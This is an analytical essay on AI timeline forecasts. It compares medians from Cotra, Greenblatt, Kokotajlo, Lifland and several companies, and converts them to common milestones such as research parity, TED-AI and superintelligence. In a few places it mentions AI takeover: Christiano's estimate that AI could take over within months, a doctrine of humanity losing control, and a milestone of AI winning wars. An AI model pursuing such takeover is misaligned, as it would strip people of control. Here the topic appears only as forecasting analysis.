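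Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used her scheme for his own forecasts in April. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) puts his median for research parity at early 2031. His median for a later milestone, "AI stack + conflict parity", was late 2034. That milestone covers everything needed to maintain and improve AI and also to win wars, from mining and construction to strategy and logistics. He considered neither number settled, and had changed his forecasts moderately in the week before publishing them.

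The table measures each forecaster's dates from April 2026. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's are the April medians from Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Years away | Later milestone | Years away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Research adequacy | About 2 | Research parity | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Cotra | Research adequacy | About 2 | Production parity | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cotra | Research parity | 3.9 | Production parity | 6.2 | 1.6 |
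| Greenblatt | Research parity | 4.9 | AI stack + conflict parity | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder (AC) | 2.2 | TED-AI | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder (AC) | 4.2 | TED-AI | 7.2 | 1.7 |

Cotra's claim is true of her own earliest and latest dates here, but "easily" is too strong for the milestones people usually confuse, such as an automated coder and an AI that matches top experts. The wait for an AI that matches top experts is 50 to 80% longer than the wait for an automated coder.

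The ratio also depends on how far away the first milestone is. If it is t years away and the second comes g years after it, the second is 1 + g/t times as far away. A two-year gap doubles a two-year forecast but adds only 10% to a 20-year one. Lee put a decade between AI directing human workers and robots replacing them, but even that gap adds only 25% to a 40-year forecast.

For the same reason, the ratio grows as the first date approaches, even if nobody changes their mind. At the start of 2029, Cotra's medians from 2026 would be a little over one year away and three and a half years away, a ratio of about 3. When a reader of the August update by Lifland and colleagues used ratios to compare forecasters, Lifland objected on similar grounds. If one median were a day away and the other ten days away, he wrote, both would justify nearly the same actions. He didn't think the difference in years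 was the right measure either, because one extra year matters more to someone who expects the event in six months than to someone who expects it in ten years.

For Cotra and Greenblatt, changing the milestone moves the date more than changing the forecaster. They differ by one year on research parity and by a little under two and a half years on the later milestone, where Greenblatt's version also requires AI to win wars. Moving from research parity to the later milestone adds nearly two and a half years to Cotra's date and almost four to Greenblatt's. But the two think alike about AI, and other pairs of forecasters differ far more, as Lee's dates show.

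These medians all predate METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so they are now more useful for estimating the time between milestones than for the dates themselves.

### When a different date is a real disagreement

A small change in the threshold can move the date by only a few months. Greenblatt gave research parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation of AI research, which he defined as the point where firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. His probability for parity rises from 30% at the end of 2028 to 50% in early 2031, or a little over nine percentage points a year. At that rate, the four-point gap between the two milestones amounts to a delay of about five months.

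Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly gave a chance of at least 60% that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). That is about twice the probability Greenblatt gave for either of his two milestones. Since Greenblatt's two probabilities differ by only four points, most of the gap between him and Clark probably reflects a real disagreement about timing rather than a difference in milestones.

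Some of the difference between Clark's and Cotra's forecasts could still come from the wording. Clark describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" and sets no minimum speed. Read strictly, this is closer to adequacy than to parity, because a system that took ten years to build a successor would qualify. Cotra expected adequacy by about 2028, so she could have agreed with Clark's 60% and kept her 2030 median for parity. But Clark also writes that AI research will be automated from end to end, which suggests he has more than bare adequacy in mind.

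An automation milestone with a high percentage can likewise be weaker than parity, even if it sounds stricter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research and development. AI could do 99 of every 100 research tasks and still fall short of adequacy if only people could make one decision on which everything else depends. If AI could make that decision, even badly, research would continue without people, and AI might be well past parity. The model's assumptions are also deliberately conservative, which partly explains its later date.

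### One definition, two standards

Forecasters can also agree on a definition's wording but apply different standards. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site in April, Lifland worked out why his date for the Automated Coder was later than Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's median settings, the model reached that milestone in June 2028. Lifland first replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast time horizons were doubling with his own slower one, which moved the date to October 2028. He then raised the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from Kokotajlo's one year, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, to his own 125 years. This moved the date to December 2029, within a month of the date he got using all his own settings.

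So 14 of the 18 months between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates came from different ideas of what an Automated Coder must be able to do. Lifland thought it would need to be more reliable than Kokotajlo did. They also counted time differently for work that many people do in parallel, which is how a coding project could take 125 years. At a steady rate of growth, the stricter requirement would have added about 31 months, because a 125-fold increase is about seven doublings and Lifland's rate is four and a half months per doubling. In the model, doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, so it adds only 14.

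A reader objected that the milestone invites this kind of dispute because no company will have to choose between firing all its programmers and giving up AI. There is also a wide gap between a company that would be ruined without its programmers and one that has already let them go because they weren't worth their salaries. The group conceded the weakness but said every alternative it had considered seemed worse. Another reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on programmers' salaries. That would be easier to observe, though a fall in the price of AI could delay it without any change in what AI can do.

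The choice of tasks can make at least as much difference. Greenblatt estimated that, compared with METR's tasks, models' time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside an AI company. If horizons double every four months, they take about 17 months to grow 20-fold and four to six months to double or triple. "AI that can do a month of software work" could therefore arrive nearly two years earlier if the work is easy to check than if it is typical of an AI company.

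Greenblatt's estimates of what AI agents can do depend on the type of task and the success rate required. He gave agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was poor. Few of their mistakes were serious because they could write tests for their own software and keep correcting it until it passed. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, he thought they made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. For easily checked tasks, he expected time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 at a 50% success rate, but only hours or days at 90%.

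A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* proposed measuring a task's length by the shortest stint each person would need if a very large team shared the work. Such a team could finish many of these projects with each member working for only a few days to fix one failing test, so the agents' horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely. He added that a one-week horizon could speed up AI research a lot under the new definition but would matter much less under the old one. A forecast that used the shorter figure with the old threshold would therefore give a date that is far too late.

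### The price of a higher threshold

The AI Futures Project's simple coding-uplift model, from August 2026, lets readers calculate how much later a stricter milestone would arrive. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the project assumes that the excess over 1x grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling of the excess every five months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder.

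The uplift after t months is then 1 + 2^(t/5), so reaching a threshold of U takes 5 × log₂(U − 1) months. To reach 20x, the excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The 5x and 100x thresholds below are added for illustration, while 32x is the median requirement in the group's full model.

| Uplift required | Excess over 1x | Doublings | Months | Date, from mid-August 2026 |
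|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 4 | 2.0 | 10 | June 2027 |
| 20x | 19 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32x | 31 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 100x | 99 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

A forecaster whose milestone is 100x will give a date almost two years later than one whose milestone is 5x, even if they agree completely about the technology. The wait is more than three times as long, which fits Cotra's claim. But the delay is small given that the threshold is 20 times as high. With exponential growth, each doubling of the excess takes five months, so choosing 32x over 20x for the Automated Coder adds less than four months. This is one reason the group trusts uplift more than time horizons, for which plausible requirements range from one year to 125 years.

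The starting point is less certain than the threshold. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest possible current uplift. That figure is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x range found by a METR study, which probably underestimated the effect because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If the excess still doubles every five months, reaching 20x would take 44 months from 1.04x, but 13 months from 4x, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey. This 31-month gap is wider than the one between the 5x and 100x thresholds.

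The starting point also depends on which work the speedup covers. Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for all AI research labour, including work where AI helps less than it does with coding. That is already close to the speedup of perhaps 2x by early 2027 that he had earlier predicted for research engineering at leading companies, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

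The five-month doubling time was a cautious choice. The figure in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The surveys also aren't strictly comparable, since the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

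The group's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 implies an Automated Coder by then too. The excess would have to double about every 3.9 months from August 2026 for uplift to reach 20x by the end of 2027. The newer forecast is therefore closer to the adjusted survey trend than to Kokotajlo's five months.

### Why medians cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting a person's median date for one milestone from their median date for a later one usually overestimates the time between the two.

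In an invented example, an automated researcher has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2030 and a 40% chance in 2045. Whenever the researcher arrives, expert-level AI has a 60% chance of following one year later and a 40% chance of following ten years later. The median date for the researcher is 2030, and the median gap is one year. Multiplying the probability of each researcher date by the probability of each gap gives the probability of each date for expert-level AI.

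| Researcher arrives | Gap | Expert-level AI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 18% | 18% |
| 2030 | 1 year | 2031 | 18% | 36% |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10 years | 2040 | 12% | 60% |
| 2045 | 1 year | 2046 | 24% | 84% |
| 2045 | 10 years | 2055 | 16% | 100% |

The median arrival date is 2030 for the researcher and 2040 for expert-level AI. The gap between the two arrivals is more likely than not to be a single year, even though the medians are ten years apart. Adding the median gap of one year to the researcher's median gives 2031, but expert-level AI has only a 36% chance of arriving by then.

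As in the earlier example of two obstacles, the error arises because a long delay at either step makes the final milestone late. It disappears if the two delays always occur together. Suppose the gap is always one year when the researcher arrives in 2028 or 2030, and always ten years when it arrives in 2045. The probabilities of the two gaps are still 60% and 40%, but the median for expert-level AI is 2031, exactly one year after the median for the researcher. The size of the error therefore depends on whether the forecaster expects a late start to mean a slow takeoff, which readers can't tell from the two medians.

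### How long between milestones

Greenblatt's forecast has the same pattern. His medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between the two events is about 1.75 years. A planner who subtracted the first two medians would expect twice as much time as Greenblatt does between AI taking over research and AI surpassing every expert.

That difference also arises partly because Greenblatt's 1.75 years applies only if research parity arrives before 2035, while his medians cover every possible date. He expects an early arrival to go with a fast takeoff, so leaving out the late arrivals also leaves out many of the longest gaps. For the same reason, he would expect a gap of less than 1.75 years if research parity came in mid-2028.

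Two quite different dates for TED-AI are therefore consistent with his view. His median is in the second half of 2034, which accounts for the chance that research parity comes very late. But if research parity arrived on his median date for it, in early 2031, he would probably expect TED-AI by about the end of 2032.

Milestones with similar medians can still happen far apart. Greenblatt's medians for TED-AI and for AI stack + conflict parity are close together. When a commenter asked why, given that the second requires fully automated factories and armies, he replied that either could come first. In a fast takeoff, AI surpasses the experts before anyone has built enough robots. In a slow one, robots and factories run by less capable AI could reach parity first, because good military robots don't require AI that can outthink the best scientists. TED-AI is therefore more likely than parity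 in the near term and less likely later on. Comparing only the medians would miss this reversal and the possible gap between the two dates.

In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the whole takeoff, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, would take less than one year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model's figures with his settings were 26% and 43%. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. If the probability rises evenly between one and three years, his median takeoff was about 2.3 years. That is slightly less than the gap of roughly two and a half years between his median dates then for the Automated Coder and TED-AI, even though TED-AI is a lower milestone than superintelligence.

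With Kokotajlo's April settings, the model's takeoff was shorter, at one year from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Changing only the speed at which AI improves at research taste to Lifland's lower value lengthened this to 1.75 years. Lifland called this setting by far the most important for the takeoff, and in August he raised his own value slightly after seeing early results from a test of research taste. That month the group also slowed the model's takeoff somewhat, because the earlier version had not allowed time for training new models with each improvement in methods.

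The link between an early start and a fast takeoff is less certain than Greenblatt's forecast suggests. The AI Futures Project's simulations show the same pattern. In 17% of all runs in the December 2025 model, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's effect on research take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. This partly reflects the group's assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also improves quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the pattern was right. He reasoned that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

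If Greenblatt is right, the typical gaps from early 2026 are too long for the forecast of a SAR in 2027, because they average over many futures in which automated research arrives later. If Kokotajlo's doubt is justified, an early arrival is no reason to shorten the gaps.

### Records for four forecasts of automated research

| Record | Cotra | Greenblatt | Clark | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Research parity; production parity | Research parity; AI stack + conflict parity; TED-AI | AI research with no humans involved; between adequacy and full automation | More than 99% automation of AI research and development |
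| Date | Early 2030; mid-2032 | Early 2031; late 2034; second half of 2034 | By the end of 2028 | Late 2032 |
| Strength of the claim | Medians | Medians; 30% for research parity by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | Median of a deliberately conservative model |
| Condition | None stated | Probably no aggressive policy to slow AI | None stated | Computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates |
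| Said when, and by whom | Spring 2026, by one person | 6 April 2026, by one person | 4 May 2026, by one person | 10 February 2026, by one researcher |

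## The plans converted to the same milestones

Estimates of the time between milestones let us put dates for different milestones on one calendar. The main records from the six cases come first, ordered roughly by the date of each statement.

| Source | Milestone | Stated date | Strength of claim | Condition | Said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence | By the end of 2029 or 2030 | Possible | None stated | July 2023 |
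| Altman | Superintelligence | March 2030 to September 2035 | Possible | None stated | September 2024 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | 2027 to 2039 | Estimate, no probability | None stated | 2024 |
| Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI | From late 2026 or 2027 | Possible | Current research trajectories | March 2025 |
| Anthropic, web page | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected | None stated | March 2025 |
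| Aguirre | Full AGI | None | "Imminent" | Development stays on course | March 2025 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 2027 | Modal year | Unclear on slowdowns | April 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | Median | Unclear on slowdowns | April 2025 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | Median | Unclear on slowdowns | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Exceptional AGI | By 2030 | Plausible | None stated | April 2025 |
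| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal | Acceptable safety | October 2025 |
| MIRI | AI well beyond humans in nearly all domains | Late 2027 to late 2030 | Possible | Recent progress continues | November 2025 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Strong AGI | After 2075 | Expected | None stated | November 2025 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Early 2036 | More likely than not | None stated | January 2026 |
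| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | About 2076 | Median | None stated | 2026 |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Likely | Scaling laws hold | June 2026 |
| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence | 2040 | Recommendation | US and Chinese governments act | July 2026 |
| Hassabis | AGI with all the brain's abilities | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 | Probable | None stated | July 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |

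Only four of these nineteen rows give a median or a numerical chance that the milestone will arrive. Converting a date to another milestone doesn't add a missing probability, so a date stated as a goal, or as when something "could" happen, does not become a forecast.

### Short gaps and long gaps

The conversion needs one gap from research parity to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and another from TED-AI to superintelligence. Greenblatt supplies both ends of a range for the first gap. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job at around 2033. But he said that if he saw AI research automated, he would expect the second milestone probably within a year. The long end of the range is the 3.5 years between his medians for research parity and TED-AI, which overstates the typical wait.

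Less evidence supports the estimates of the gap from TED-AI to superintelligence. The low estimate, three months, roughly matches the pace of *AI 2027*, where superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within about four months. The high estimate, two years, is an assumption, consistent with the 40% chance Lifland gave in December 2025 that the whole takeoff would last more than three years.

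| Step | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Research parity to TED-AI | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| TED-AI to superintelligence | 3 months | 2 years |

Powerful AI, Exceptional AGI and strong AGI all count as TED-AI here, with no gap. OpenAI's automated researcher counts as research parity. These are the statements that give an expectation, a median or a goal:

| Statement | TED-AI, short gaps | TED-AI, long gaps | Superintelligence, short gaps | Superintelligence, long gaps |
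|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web page (expected) | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Same | Early to mid-2027 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 (median) | Mid-2028 | Same | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland, April 2025 (median) | Mid-2031 | Same | Autumn 2031 | Mid-2033 |
| OpenAI's researcher (goal) | March 2029 | September 2031 | June 2029 | September 2033 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan (expected) | After 2075 | Same | After 2075 | After 2077 |
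| Amodei, June 2026 (likely) | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Same | Autumn 2027 to autumn 2028 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (near even odds) | About the end of 2027 | Same | Early 2028 | End of 2029 |

The superintelligence dates in the median rows are probably a little early, because adding a typical gap to a median date leaves out the long delays.

The next table lists statements that give a date only as possible, or give a range without a probability, so its dates are bounds. In this table, OpenAI's "this decade" and Google DeepMind's "by 2030" both extend to the end of 2030, the latest date each phrase could mean.

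| Statement | TED-AI, short gaps | TED-AI, long gaps | Superintelligence, short gaps | Superintelligence, long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | By autumn 2030 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 | Same |
| Altman, 2024 | By June 2035 | By September 2033 | By September 2035 | Same |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2027 to 2039 | 2025 to 2037 | 2027 to 2039 | Same |
| Anthropic's submission | From late 2026 | Same | From early 2027 | From late 2028 |
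| Google DeepMind | By the end of 2030 | Same | By early 2031 | By the end of 2032 |
| MIRI | By late 2030 | Same | By early 2031 | By late 2032 |

The long-gap cell for the early end of ControlAI's range is already wrong, because it required TED-AI in 2025. Anyone who still thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027 therefore has to believe that the gap between TED-AI and superintelligence is short.

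Two plans give their own gap between an earlier milestone and superintelligence. *AI 2027* goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo slowed that to 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they put the pace nearer 75%, at which a twelve-month takeoff would last sixteen months. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2040* pauses at TED-AI in the mid-2030s as a matter of policy, about five years before its superintelligence. They also report that *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, so neither date is much of a forecast.

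Four rows are not converted. Aguirre gave no date, and Hassabis did not specify a skill level. Cotra and Lee gave dates for an AI population with its own factories and power stations, which could come before or after TED-AI.

### From March 2028 to the end of 2029

OpenAI's goal and Anthropic's expectation are the easiest pair to misread, because the stated dates are only about a year apart. On its web page, Anthropic expects powerful AI by early 2027, taken here as March. OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher in March 2028.

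If the researcher amounts to research parity, TED-AI comes later. Greenblatt's median for the gap between parity and TED-AI is 1.75 years (21 months), provided that parity arrives before 2035. Adding that to March 2028 gives December 2029. Anthropic's date stays at March 2027 because powerful AI is already roughly TED-AI. The two companies' dates for the same milestone are then two years and nine months apart.

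Greenblatt would probably shorten this gap, because March 2028 is early by his standards and Redwood Research reports that he expects a smaller gap if parity comes around then. With a one-year gap, TED-AI would arrive in March 2029, two years after Anthropic's date.

The converted dates depend more on how the two milestones are read than on the size of the gap. OpenAI's researcher might be nearer to full automation, which would leave about a year to TED-AI. Or it might only reach adequacy, where AI can just barely keep research going alone. In Cotra's spring forecasts, adequacy comes about two years before parity, so this reading would delay TED-AI to December 2031. Powerful AI can also be read in different ways. If "most disciplines" is a low enough bar, powerful AI might be no harder than research parity, and Anthropic's date would then imply TED-AI in December 2028. If Amodei's millions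 of fast copies put it slightly above TED-AI, the implied date is about December 2026.

| How much later OpenAI's date is | Powerful AI is at research parity | Powerful AI is TED-AI | Powerful AI is slightly above TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher is near full automation | 3 months | 2 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Researcher is at research parity | 1 year | 2 years 9 months | 3 years |
| Researcher is at adequacy | 3 years | 4 years 9 months | 5 years |

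Anthropic's date is earlier in every cell, by between three months and five years. When both milestones are at parity, the difference returns to the original one year, because the same gap is added to both dates.

OpenAI's date is also a goal, while Anthropic's is an expectation. The calculation shows when TED-AI would arrive if OpenAI met its goal exactly, so a difference from Anthropic's date doesn't necessarily mean the two companies disagree.

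### Statements made in the same season

Some of the difference between any two dates comes from what the forecasters knew at the time. Anthropic's web page and *AI 2027* came out within a month of each other, so comparing them is fair. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. The AI Futures Project records April 2025 medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Counting from March 2027 to the middle of those years, Anthropic's date was 15 months earlier than Kokotajlo's and more than four years earlier than Lifland's.

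Anthropic publicly predicted even faster progress than *AI 2027*, a few weeks before that scenario came out and became known for its short timelines. In the scenario, the fictional company has only a superhuman coder in March 2027. Anthropic expected real systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by then.

Anthropic's submission to the White House, by contrast, said powerful AI could emerge from late 2026, and neither forecaster's median conflicts with that. Whether Anthropic and the AI Futures Project disagreed in the spring of 2025 therefore depends on which of Anthropic's two sentences one quotes. Greenblatt (2025), writing that November, used the firmer one. He described Anthropic as the only AI company he knew of with official AGI timelines and said he thought the prediction was unlikely to come true.

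Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of forecasts and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. This rule comes from short-term forecasts and may not hold over years. If it does, multiplying Anthropic's two-year forecast of March 2025 by the same factor of one to three gives a range from March 2027 to March 2031. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 falls inside that range, and Lifland's of mid-2031 falls just outside.

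By the summer of 2026 the dates had moved closer together. In June Amodei thought powerful AI likely between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was early 2029 at the latest. For the Automated Coder, a lower milestone, Lifland and colleagues gave medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). So Lifland expected full automation of coding well after Amodei expected powerful AI. OpenAI was still aiming for March 2028, four months after Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder.

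In November the AI Futures Project revised its forecast to about even odds of TED-AI by the end of 2027, the middle of Amodei's June window. That date differs from the one on Anthropic's web page by only nine months, but the two statements were made 20 months apart, and the forecasters changed their forecasts substantially in between.

### What changes after conversion

The three most quoted dates are early 2027 (Anthropic), 2027 (*AI 2027*) and March 2028 (OpenAI), which span about 12 months. When all three are converted to TED-AI, and the forecasters' medians replace the modal year, they span 51 months assuming short gaps and 54 months assuming long ones.

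Most of that increase comes from replacing the mode with the medians, which stretches the span to 51 months by itself because Lifland's median is in 2031. The gap between research parity and TED-AI adds at most another three months, but it has a much larger effect on OpenAI's place in the order. Before conversion, OpenAI's March 2028 comes a few months before Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and more than three years before Lifland's mid-2031. After conversion, OpenAI's date comes after Kokotajlo's with either gap, and just after Lifland's as well with the long gap.

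OpenAI's statements can all be true. If it meets its goal in March 2028, it will have 33 months until the end of 2030, the later reading of "this decade". Greenblatt's gap would take 21 of those months, leaving a year to get from TED-AI to superintelligence. With long gaps, superintelligence would arrive in September 2033, too late for "this decade" but well within Altman's few thousand days.

Some plans with different dates don't actually disagree. The years in the titles of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are thirteen years apart, but 2040 is a goal rather than a forecast. Anthropic's submission describes powerful AI as possible from about 2027, and Google DeepMind describes it as plausible by 2030. The same person could believe both, despite the three-year gap.

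The strongest remaining agreement is between Amodei in June 2026 and the AI Futures Project in November. Both put roughly the same milestone around the turn of 2028, and both mean more than that it could happen then. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and MIRI all accept the weaker claim that TED-AI is possible by the end of 2030, but so could someone who gives it a 10% chance by then and has a median of 2050.

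Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with nearly everyone else under any conversion. They accepted the same definition of strong AGI as their opponents, and the long gaps here add up to five and a half years, which cannot account for a difference of four decades.

### Whose view of takeoff?

One weakness of these conversions is that they combine one organisation's goal with another person's view of takeoff. "TED-AI in December 2029" adds Greenblatt's 1.75 years to OpenAI's goal, but OpenAI has not endorsed that figure. Its leaders might think the step from its researcher to TED-AI takes six months. Someone with long timelines might think it takes ten years, because AI would first need data from medicine, law and every other field. In that case, TED-AI would not arrive until 2038 even if OpenAI had its researcher on time. Tadepalli calls this step the crux of disagreements about superintelligence.

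Even within one group, the gap depends partly on judgment. The AI Futures Project explains that Halstead adjusted the model's output by hand in August. In each simulated future, he capped the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. In a quarter of the simulated futures, he also set a minimum of six months, in case AI research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

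If g is the unknown time from research parity to TED-AI, OpenAI's goal implies TED-AI at March 2028 plus g. We can then work out what g would have to be for two dates to agree.

| Date for TED-AI | Gap needed to match OpenAI's goal |
|---|---|
| Lifland, mid-2031 | About 3.25 years |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2028 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's web page, March 2027 | Minus 1 year |

The first two are possible, so whether OpenAI's goal fits either forecaster's median depends on one's view of takeoff. The third is not possible, because AI that equals the top experts at virtually all cognitive work can also do AI research and so should not arrive a year before research parity. Anthropic's date and OpenAI's goal therefore differ under any view of takeoff, as long as powerful AI is at least as hard to build as OpenAI's automated researcher.

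The gap can also change as evidence comes in. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates when AI will automate its own research from whether progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The second depends on whether the feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more research and so produces more capable AI, is strong enough to keep speeding up with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson thinks METR's November report is strong evidence that automation will start earlier and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. If he is right, a forecast that moves research parity earlier but keeps an April 2026 estimate of the gap leaves out the second update.

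In a fast takeoff, where AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in a few months, it hardly matters which milestone a date refers to. But with every gap set to zero, the three well-known dates still span 51 months, because forecasters disagree about when the takeoff starts and because a modal year is not a median. A few months can also matter a great deal to a safety plan that relies on using AI researchers before superintelligence arrives. Counted from research parity, the time available for this is five and a half years under the long gaps and 15 months under the short ones.

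### Agreement built on shared evidence

When several forecasts agree, the agreement is worth more if their authors reached it separately. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between each pair of six forecasts is 0.5, an invented figure, they count as 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7, independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation never raises the total above two.

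Forecasts of AI rely on a few common sources, and METR is the most important. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In November, Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence on their new forecast. Greenblatt cites METR's measurements among his reasons for expecting faster progress, though he also ran his own experiments. The reading list for Wiblin's episode on the timelines of 2026 includes METR, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and Greenblatt, but the AI Futures Project and Greenblatt had already used METR's work.

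The same report prompted many of the November revisions. Mowshowitz names Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the people who reevaluated their timelines in response to it. Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Treating these revisions as separate confirmations would count METR's evidence several times. If METR overestimated Anthropic's speedup, many of the new dates are too early for the same reason.

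This makes the agreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project weaker evidence. Amodei runs the company that METR studied, so he presumably saw the acceleration from inside before the forecasters read about it. Their dates match partly because both reflect what was happening at Anthropic. Shared evidence can still be good evidence, and forecasters who ignored METR just to stay independent would lose information. The match shows that two parties drew similar conclusions from that evidence, but it is a poor check on whether Anthropic's progress will carry over to other fields.

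The plans also cite each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues open *AI 2027* by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. That sentence combines predictions based on three different definitions, although the scenario itself rests on trends, wargames and expert feedback. ControlAI and MIRI also took dates from Altman and from Lifland and colleagues.

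Past forecasts suggest that forecasters' errors are highly correlated. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasters mostly agreed that progress would be slower and were wrong, so a consensus on early dates could also be wrong.

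### A published range that mixes milestones

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, divides expert opinion by what people think advanced AI will do. The "dominance doctrine" is that whoever builds superintelligence first will overpower everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" is that humanity will lose control of it, and the "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over much human work without overturning the basic order of economies and states. According to the paper, believers in dominance expect superintelligence soon, "with some forecasting dates as early as 2026 to 2029".

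That sentence has no citation. The paper later cites three works for a similar claim, that there is a good chance of superintelligence within the next few years. Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives 2026 or 2027 as the earliest date for a country of geniuses in a datacenter, his phrase for powerful AI. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner considers 2027 plausible for AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The third, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues, is mainly a proposal for how states could deter one another from racing. Amodei's date is for something like TED-AI and Aschenbrenner's is for something like research parity, and neither is for superintelligence.

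Converting the dates changes the later end of the range most. Amodei's dates, counted from the middle of each year, put superintelligence between autumn 2026 with the short gap and mid-2029 with the long one. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 puts it between autumn 2028 with short gaps and the end of 2032 with long ones. A range of "2026 to 2029" for superintelligence would become roughly late 2026 to 2032, still based on dates that their authors called possible or plausible.

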